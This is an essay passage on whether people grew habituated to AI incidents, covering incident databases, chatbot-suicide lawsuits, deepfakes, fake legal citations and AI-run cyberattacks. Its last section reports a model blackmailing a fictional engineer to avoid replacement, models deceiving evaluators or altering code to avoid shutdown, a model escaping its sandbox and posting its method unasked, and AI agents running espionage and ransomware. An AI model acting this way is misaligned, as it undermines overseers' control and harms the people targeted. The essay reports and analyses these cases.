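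The OECD's automated method is quick, covers many languages and has no backlog like the AIID's, but it may turn a story that runs for weeks into several incidents. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling older entries to match, so comparisons across that month are risky until it finishes. The daily output is also uncertain, since the OECD gives it as around 10 incidents and hazards in one part of its description and 30 in another.

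The OECD monitor's software can apply its labels too broadly. In July 2026 it classed as an incident a report that a company had replaced most of its software developers with an AI model, although the OECD's own entry describes the account as "unverified and anonymous". By mid-September the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards. One was a battle in which a Ukrainian naval drone worked as intended and destroyed a Russian one.

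Hazards are a bigger problem for anyone studying habituation, because the hazard count rises when people react to AI. Of 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were hazards, and seven of those recorded people warning about AI or trying to restrain it. They included a speech by China's security minister, an appeal from the UN's human rights chief and a study of overreliance on chatbots. Two entries for the same day appear to describe the same statements by company leaders about slowing AI development. If a researcher divided official responses by the number of hazards, a month of public alarm would increase both numbers, and the resulting ratio could be mistaken for a sign of indifference. The incident count alone is safer, and Stanford HAI uses it.

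### Correcting for growing use and late reports

The count of AI incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists report more incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes with methods that health agencies apply to incomplete disease figures.

For self-driving vehicles, the average gap between an incident and its report was 170 days. A curve fitted to these delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. The curve can be used to estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been reported. As an invented example, if 60% of incidents are usually reported within three months, 30 known cases from the latest quarter imply about 50 in total.

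They then divide by exposure, meaning how much people use the technology. For self-driving vehicles they use miles driven in California, which companies must report to the state. Nobody keeps such records for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues count the "stars" (bookmarks) that programmers gave eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. Finally, they allow for media attention by including Google searches for "deepfake" in a regression. In outline, the model for each month is:

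log(expected incidents) = a + b × search interest + log(exposure)

The constants a and b are estimated from the data. Exposure has no such constant, so if the use of deepfake tools doubles, the predicted number of incidents also doubles. Abraham and colleagues treat whatever the model does not explain as a change in the underlying risk.

California requires self-driving vehicle companies to report collisions within ten days, so its records can be used to test whether press-based counts track actual collisions. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, so one accounts for under 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant correlation. An algorithm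 that detects abrupt shifts found five in the state's series, only two of which also appeared in the AIID's.

This result makes it much harder to use the AIID to track month-to-month changes in harm. It matters less for long-term totals, and newspapers have good reason to ignore minor scrapes that companies must report. People who know the industry could also learn more from the same entries. Abraham and colleagues used the reports, without the state's data, to identify when Waymo's cars arrived on California's roads and when its rival Cruise followed and later withdrew.

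From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of self-driving vehicle incidents in the AIID was flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change. The researchers warn more broadly that raw counts will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

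Judging how dangerous AI is requires the number of incidents per use, and if that rate were falling, a calmer public might be better informed. But habituation depends on how often people encounter incidents, so the right measure for it is the raw number of incidents in the news, even if that gives a misleading picture of safety.

The deepfake results are closer to what habituation requires. The adjusted risk was low before March 2022, then rose and stayed at a higher level, with almost no trend, for the 43 months until the data ended in September 2025. Abraham and colleagues call this state "endemic", the epidemiologist's word for a disease that is always present. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but their measure of exposure is weak. GitHub stars show what interests programmers and miss the commercial apps that many fraudsters and schoolchildren use. Because the model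 also includes searches, it will count some of the real increase as publicity if a wave of deepfakes makes people search for the word.

### How much of it was moderate

Atherton sorts each batch by type of harm. The categories differ slightly between the two most recent roundups, so the table below merges a few to make the batches comparable.

| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
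|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
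| Policing and automated decisions by institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

Scams, political fakes, faulty documents and misuses of identity make up 83 of the 148 incidents in the later batch, or 56%. They usually lead to lost money, embarrassment or a corrected record. Some victims lost ruinous sums, such as the nearly $1 million that an Ontario pensioner lost to a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, but few readers elsewhere would feel threatened by such incidents. At least seven of the 148 concern deaths, including suicides and a US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. In several of the seven, AI's role is alleged.

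So most of the incidents were moderate, and many were repetitive. Atherton describes the scams in the batch for November 2025 to January 2026 as variations on the same playbook, in which a familiar face endorses an investment, an ad on a social network carries the video, and the victim transfers money. According to the previous quarter's post, such fraud had already become ordinary. People would probably get used to moderate, repetitive incidents like these fastest.

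The mix of incidents changed, though. In early 2026 Atherton noticed a cluster of AI agents deleting databases, files and family photographs, a kind of failure that had been rare in earlier batches. Boredom with deepfake adverts alone would not explain a weak reaction to these deletions.

### Did coverage keep pace?

The OECD introduces its monitor by saying that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news", which could be mistaken for evidence of fatigue. In a conference talk about the same system, the OECD's team reported that the number of incidents was rising while their rate relative to all AI events remained stable. The two statements may cover different periods, but the share was not rising in either.

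A fall in the share of AI news events that are incidents or hazards would show at most that other AI news had grown faster, not that journalists or readers had tired of incidents. The total also includes events such as product launches, share prices, data centres and chip exports. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 AI events a day are incidents or hazards, which is 3%. If incidents and hazards then rise by half to 45 while AI news doubles to 2,000 events, the share drops to 2.25%, even though the press is reporting more incidents than before and readers are seeing more of them.

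The measure also counts an incident with two articles the same as one with two thousand. If newspapers halved their coverage of every incident but still mentioned each one, the OECD's share would not change. Fatigue could lower the share only if editors stopped covering some incidents altogether, and the rising totals suggest this did not happen on a large scale.

In the working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. The shares add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall while the number of articles about it grows.

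The number of reports per incident is a closer measure of attention. By 13 October 2025 the AIID held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, or 4.4 each. In September 2026 its home page listed report number 7977 under Incident 1697, which would imply about 4.7 each. The second figure is rough because the numbering may include reports that editors have removed. Still, there is no sign here that coverage per incident was collapsing as incidents increased.

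The average can mislead, however, because some types of incident attract more coverage than others. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 self-driving incidents with 565 reports, or 7.5 each, and 296 deepfake incidents with 1,114 reports, or 3.8 each. An archive split evenly between the two would average 5.6 reports per incident. If deepfakes grew to four-fifths of the total, the average would drop to 4.5, even though coverage per incident had not changed for either type. Testing whether coverage kept pace would require following one type of incident over time.

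The average may also be biased in the other direction. An incident enters the AIID only if somebody has reported it, so the average leaves out any that every newspaper ignored. If news editors grew bored and dropped the smallest stories first, the archive would be left with bigger incidents, and fatigue could raise the number of reports per incident. The AIID's editors also choose which articles to attach, and older incidents have had longer to collect them. A stable average of four or five reports per incident is therefore weak evidence that the press stayed interested.

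Search data might show whether readers became habituated to AI incidents. Researchers have used Google searches to track interest in hurricanes from one storm to the next, and the same method would suit AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues use searches for "deepfake" only to keep surges of publicity from inflating their estimate of risk. They describe the surges in media attention after deaths involving self-driving vehicles as short-lived. Interest in almost any news story fades within weeks, and a single worldwide index for one word cannot show whether later peaks were lower than comparable earlier ones.

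Repeated incidents sometimes became a news story together. On 2 February 2026, after reading the 108 latest AIID entries, Atherton wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". According to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* reported four days later that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed this to a "study". They object that an informal blog post should not be treated as a study, and they are right that the AIID cannot measure how common fraud is. But the newspaper did report on the accumulation of cases, most of which were too small for it to cover individually.

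## Did repeated harms to individuals come to seem routine?

Averages across a whole archive can hide a loss of interest in one kind of AI incident, so this section follows three kinds of harm that recurred often enough to trace from their first prominent case to their latest: chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, AI-made sexual images of real people, and court filings that cite nonexistent cases. By 2026, new cases of all three were familiar news. Officials kept acting on all three, but only the chatbots and the sexual images led to new laws.

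### Chatbots, suicide and violence

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented or celebrity personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. One of her lawyers, Meetali Jain, founded the legal campaign group Tech Justice Law. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), Jain filed the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies and spent two years listening to people describe what chatbots had done to them and their families.

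Other parents came forward. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Three weeks later, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said her son had stopped eating, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm with a knife in front of his siblings. She blamed his months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The family had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media. These precautions made it hard to blame the parents and turned legislators' attention to the product.

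Atherton called August to October 2025 a heavy quarter for incidents linking chatbots to self-harm and death, but cautioned that the records do not always establish cause. The archive also logged OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages, or 500,000 in every billion, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

By then states had begun to pass laws. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. A New York law with similar requirements took effect that November. Character.AI restricted its service for under-18s in October, and in early 2026 it settled several of the families' suits, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Because of the settlements, no jury decided in those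 cases whether a chatbot had caused a death.

State attorneys general became the main plaintiffs in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, alleging that the service, which had more than 20 million monthly users, encourages suicide and self-injury and exposes minors to sexual exploitation. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted that the state's outside law firm had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction, and predicted many more such suits that year.

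The prediction was right, although news reports had started presenting each new case as one of a series. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, introduced her as "yet another parent", and The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) called hers the latest lawsuit of its kind. But CBS News also devoted a feature to the case, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Phrases like "yet another" are weak evidence of boredom, since they also convey that the problem keeps happening.

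The incidents were also changing. At least six of the 11 chatbot cases that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 involve violence or threats against other people. They include an allegation that ChatGPT helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and reports that an attacker used it to prepare a school stabbing in Finland the following month. In a suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

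Repeated harms can strengthen the legal response even as readers lose interest in them. A company can plausibly say that the first death was unforeseeable. After a dozen complaints about the same kind of conversation, it can still say that it did not know what a particular user intended, but it can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analysed their complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. As evidence, they list suicides, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.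 The states used quite different kinds of incidents, some of which might never have led to a lawsuit on their own, to support a single accusation.

The states borrowed heavily from earlier cases against social media companies, which had led to a settlement with Meta in August 2026. Like the Meta complaints, the new ones allege that the company built dependency in its users and collected children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same two days, four of them through Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already brought a dozen against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's announcement (2026) mentions the death of a 15-year-old.

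Oregon sued OpenAI in November. The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). It also claims that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

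States filed at least 11 suits over chatbots in 2026, nine of them in October and November. The number of new chatbot incidents in the AIID barely changed over the year, with 9 from February to April and 11 from May to July, so legal action per incident rose. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and can fairly be counted as one decision. Even then, states were suing over chatbots at least as often at the end of the year as at the start, and both Republican and Democratic attorneys general were filing the suits.

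### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In May, 404 Media had linked the service's new advertisements, content filters and intrusive age checks to the poor economics of many AI apps and to regulation prompted by accusations over users' deaths. The bankruptcy should therefore not be attributed to the deaths alone.

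Officials reacted quickly to the sale of Character.AI's assets, which included users' conversations. About 40 attorneys general objected in November. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an example from their court filing, in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." According to Harrison Dupré, the attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

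On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the app for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The company said that no accounts or data of under-18s would pass to Smirks and Pangs, and that existing users would keep their chat histories. Both sales still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

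By then Setzer had been dead for almost three years. If officials had grown used to harm from chatbots, they could easily have ignored a technical dispute about a failed company's assets.

### Sexual deepfakes

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which spread through messaging groups. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine the case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of harm to children published in October. The girls had never used the app, so no safety setting on their accounts could have protected them.

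Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, campaigned for a federal law after a classmate made similar images of her the same year. The resulting TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Congress had therefore acted before the largest of these scandals. In January 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs and post the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the company restricted the feature. Sexual deepfakes were not new by then, but a large company had put the tool inside a mainstream social network, where anyone could see it working.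 Habituation theory predicts such a strong reaction when a familiar stimulus returns in a more intense form, but the reaction would also fit a public that had never habituated.

School cases continued to follow much the same pattern as the one in Almendralejo. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes one in Texas, one in Illinois and one in Tasmania. It also includes two prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors accuse Cornelius Shannon of New Jersey of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, and Arturo Hernandez of Texas of publishing deepfake pornography of women. A court in Egypt convicted a man of using fabricated sexual content to blackmail a relative, and a Pennsylvania man was accused of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Officials pursued these cases even though they drew far less international attention than the Grok scandal.

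Jiao and colleagues trace the trend over the longest period. They collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents that harmed or could have harmed a minor, and two team members classified each by hand. About a third (447) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Incidents of all kinds were rare until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022. Malicious use followed the same pattern, which the researchers link to deepfake abuse, grooming and impersonation becoming more visible.

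Newspapers and other public sources reported more cases, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The study took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents (86%) from the OECD's monitor, which tends to split one long-running story into several incidents. The researchers removed duplicates but acknowledge that archives may still record related events separately. They also warn that public reports favour sudden, shocking events that a court can deal with, and miss harms that build up in private. For example, a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may not make the news unless it ends in a crisis.

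The researchers' figures also show that the number of incidents does not determine how strongly governments respond. They list 69 incidents under self-harm and 447 sexual cases. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because they gave each child's harm a single label and classed Setzer's suicide as loss of life. Even so, the much smaller number of chatbot suicides led to state laws and many lawsuits.

### Invented citations

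Language models can produce convincing references to court cases that do not exist. In the first famous example, two New York lawyers handling a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

Cases multiplied quickly after that. A public list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin grew from about 120 decisions in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November. The AIID holds only a sample of them. At least nine of the entries Atherton added between May and July 2026 concern false citations or quotations in legal proceedings. Seven of the nine date from 2024 or 2025, so they were added between about six months and almost two years late. In four of those seven, courts had sanctioned the lawyers. Of the two from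 2026, one involved a court fight over the Trump administration's layoffs and the other involved Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States. The late entries may simply reflect an editorial backlog, but the pattern fits the idea that a famous firm's fake citation was still news after an unknown lawyer's no longer was.

The sources of the errors changed too. One 2026 entry involves errors blamed on a research tool sold specifically to lawyers, and another concerns an Indian tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents in a decision. Atherton's roundup for late 2025 had already included a filing in an Australian murder case and two judges who publicly admitted to AI-made errors. Because the people who were supposed to catch the mistakes had made them, these cases are arguably more alarming than the Avianca brief.

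Judges had not become indifferent. The same roundup describes how, in July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers from a case, a much heavier penalty than a fine, and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She punished the offence more severely because it kept recurring, which is closer to sensitisation than to habituation.

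Sanctions had become routine in the way speeding tickets are. Courts kept imposing them, but reporters had little reason to cover each one. This was still a problem, because heavier penalties evidently did not stop the errors and few people outside the courts were watching.

### What Reddit users complained about

News reports and court cases cover only some of the harm that people experience. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest on Reddit. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. The monthly number of such posts rose throughout the period.

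This is some evidence against general weariness, because people who saw such harms as normal would have less reason to write about them. But the researchers attribute the rise to wider use of AI as well as greater awareness, and more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. Someone whom a chatbot has misled for the first time is not habituated, even if many others have complained before. Also, in a checked sample, about three in ten of the posts the software flagged were not about AI harm.

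The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, 16% as false or inaccurate output and 14% as psychological distress, with some posts in more than one group. Emotional harm nevertheless led to most of the lawsuits. Some users reported becoming targets of "revenge porn" after a widely used AI tool introduced a feature for removing people's clothes in photographs and posting the results publicly. The researchers do not name the tool, but the description fits Grok.

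The sharpest surges of emotional posts that the researchers examined came from people who had lost a chatbot they were attached to. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, expressed this grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Smaller rises followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s and its later change of models. Some users were therefore angry about measures that parents and legislators had demanded. As with gun laws after mass shootings, a strong reaction does not show what people want done.

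### Why only some harms led to new laws

Victims mattered, partly because the public could picture them. People knew Setzer's name and face, his mother was willing to speak, and Berry could describe what had happened to her. An invented citation usually harms a client or wastes an opponent's time, and the court can often correct it before anyone loses a case. Deaths and the sexual humiliation of children are also worse harms, and legislators did not need many cases to act. The Reddit figures suggest that false output would have come first if frequency had decided the matter.

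But suffering alone did not keep a harm from seeming routine, as deepfake scams show. They were the largest group in the AIID's two most recent batches, and many had identifiable victims who had lost their savings. One investment scam, Quantum AI, had reportedly been running in many countries since about 2020, and by late 2025 the AIID was turning its entry on the scam into a central record for the scattered cases. Fraud was already a crime, and the people committing it were often anonymous and abroad. By contrast, families who blamed a chatbot could sue an identifiable American company with money to pay damages, and prosecutors could often trace whoever had posted a sexual deepfake.

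The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases were also organised. The same lawyers carried arguments, documents and tactics from one family's suit to the next, and a firm with experience of opioid and social media litigation worked for Kentucky. Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in a single California proceeding. Concern can accumulate this way because lawyers keep their files and expertise after news coverage fades. No comparable group formed around invented citations. The people harmed were opposing parties in unrelated disputes, and each could seek an immediate remedy from the judge handling the case.

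That remedy explains most of the difference. American lawyers were already responsible for checking what they submitted, and federal judges could already punish them, so a new statute would have added little. The old rules fitted sexual deepfakes badly, since before 2025 no federal criminal law clearly covered AI-made sexual images of adults. A bill to fill the gap had been before Congress since 2024, so legislators had something to pass, as they did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Chatbots fell in between. States could use existing consumer protection laws, but it was less clear that those laws covered a conversation, which is one reason some states sued while others wrote new rules.

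The chatbot and deepfake cases had young victims, severe harm, committed campaigners and a gap in the law, whereas the citation cases had almost none of these. With only three series, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed. The effect of repetition also varied by setting. It gave the states suing OpenAI more incidents to cite and gave Judge Manasco a reason to go beyond a fine, but it led the press to report a lawyer's fake citation mainly when the lawyer was famous.

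## Why did AI-run cyberattacks and early escapes draw little reaction before July 2026?

Unlike chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes, most AI-run cyberattacks had no victims whom the public could picture. Neither did the first reports of AI models escaping containment, the restricted computing environment in which a company tests a model. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several such episodes from the previous nine months that it says should have alarmed Washington. Officials became alarmed only after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

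The essayist mainly blames how the incidents were presented, because companies mentioned some only in long documents and left small security firms to report others. But several of the incidents got more attention than the essayist acknowledges. Officials responded to two of them within two weeks, though their concern was foreign hackers and insecure software.

### A blackmail test in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs of one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement.

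News outlets in many countries reported the result, but the engineer did not exist, so officials had no victim to protect. It was one of a growing number of such findings. In *Q&A* (February 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy institute, the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili described models that deceived evaluators or changed code to avoid being shut down during research. She said similar behaviour was appearing in commercial systems and was "often dismissed as 'glitches'".

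Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues proposed five severity levels for such events, so that policymakers would know when to step in. The third and fourth levels differ mainly in whether people can still reverse what has happened. Without a shared scale, a legislator who read about the blackmail test had no easy way to tell a curiosity from an early sign of danger.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80–90% of the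 work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. However, the AI sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

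Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts, warning the affected organisations and working with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the story the same day, and the essayist recalls front-page coverage and extensive discussion online.

Congress reacted within two weeks. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported the request. On 2 December Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), one from each party, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates US cybersecurity policy. They asked when Anthropic had notified the government, whether the group had targeted US agencies, and whether the director knew of any similar attacks.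 They wanted answers by 9 January.

The hearing took place on 17 December, 34 days after the disclosure. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared for the company. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists him alongside witnesses from Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm. The essayist considered it a sleepy event that grouped GTG-1002 with unrelated technologies. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, a policy commentary, described the hearing as an in-depth discussion of the operation.

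Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) suggests why so little came of it. Members of both parties took the threat seriously but were still working out how regulation would work. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, called the hearing an "exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts. The other chair, Andy Ogles, raised the possibility of a working group with industry. The witnesses asked for faster sharing of threat information and common security standards, neither of which would have slowed AI development. Congress had no agreed proposal ready, unlike after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and by the new year the press had moved on.

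### Nine Mexican agencies

Soon after the hearing, an attacker began using Claude Code and a model from OpenAI against the Mexican government. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that the campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Claude Code issued about 75% of the commands the attacker sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Accounts differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

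The stolen data included tax and voter records. The essayist adds that the attacker took records of domestic violence victims and gained control of the infrastructure behind Jalisco state's computer systems. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also carried out much of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. Without being asked, Claude had identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment as a valuable target, but the attackers failed to disrupt the equipment.

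Gambit Security, a young Israeli company, made the Mexican government breach public in late February. Bloomberg's story, carried by the trade publication Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), described about a month of activity. The OECD's monitor recorded the breach straight away in *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to recover, so it came out three days after Anthropic announced a new model that dominated news about AI and hacking.

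Bloomberg covered the breach, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reported that the researchers wanted it to be a "wake-up call", so the essayist's phrase "wildly under-reported" is too strong. Anthropic, whose product had carried out most of the attack, did not give the breach a dedicated announcement like the one for GTG-1002. The essayist also found little or no reaction from policymakers. Congress had held a hearing within five weeks of the GTG-1002 announcement but showed no similar interest in the Mexican case.

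### The Mythos Preview escape

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the general public and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The system card describes a test of an earlier version in which a simulated user told the model to try to escape a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. Anthropic reported that the model gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email.

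Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic called this concerning, but pointed out that the model had not reached its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any internal company systems, so it could not have run independently. According to the essay, this case should feel "deeply similar" to the incidents of July 2026. The posting is similar, but the model had been told to escape, so its escape is weaker evidence that a model would break out on its own initiative.

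Officials reacted to Mythos the same day, but their concern was the risk of cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's hacking and defensive abilities with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributed the meeting to those talks.

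Five weeks later, members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director to plan for the large number of software flaws that AI was about to uncover. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), also asked for trusted defenders to get wider access to AI tools that find such flaws.

Most coverage concerned the model's hacking skills, but the escape did get some attention. Futurism retold the sandwich story, and the Institute for Security and Technology published an analysis, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the unrequested posting and dates from 30 July, sixteen weeks after Anthropic disclosed the posting. The entry has three reports, one of which is the system card.

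### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described what it considered the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. In a ransomware attack, the attacker makes a victim's data unusable to demand payment. Sysdig called the attacker JadePuffer and did not identify the victim. The agent once fixed a failed step in 31 seconds, much faster than a person could.

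"From start to finish" needs some qualification. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation, and probably obtained an important password earlier. A rival security company was calmer still. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) judged the operator unskilled because the attack kept no keys for restoring the data and gave no address for a bitcoin payment, which left the victim no workable way to pay for recovery.

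JadePuffer reached more than the handful of niche security outlets the essay claims. Within days, a Pakistani national newspaper, The News International, published *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), and the technology site The Next Web published *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026), which described an attack with no human directing it. Later that month, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second campaign. Clark had already told CyberScoop that he did not expect the first attack to be the last.

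The official response to JADEPUFFER was technical. Thailand's national cyber response team passed on the findings on 6 July in ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026). On 9 July WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities, issued an alert, *JadePuffer Ransomware* (2026), which reported more than 1,300 encrypted configuration records. On 7 July, six days after Sysdig reported a nearly fully autonomous attack, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers would soon be able to run fully autonomous ones and announced a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to defend critical systems. Assured (2026) discussed the plan alongside JadePuffer but did not present it as a response.

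### Was presentation to blame?

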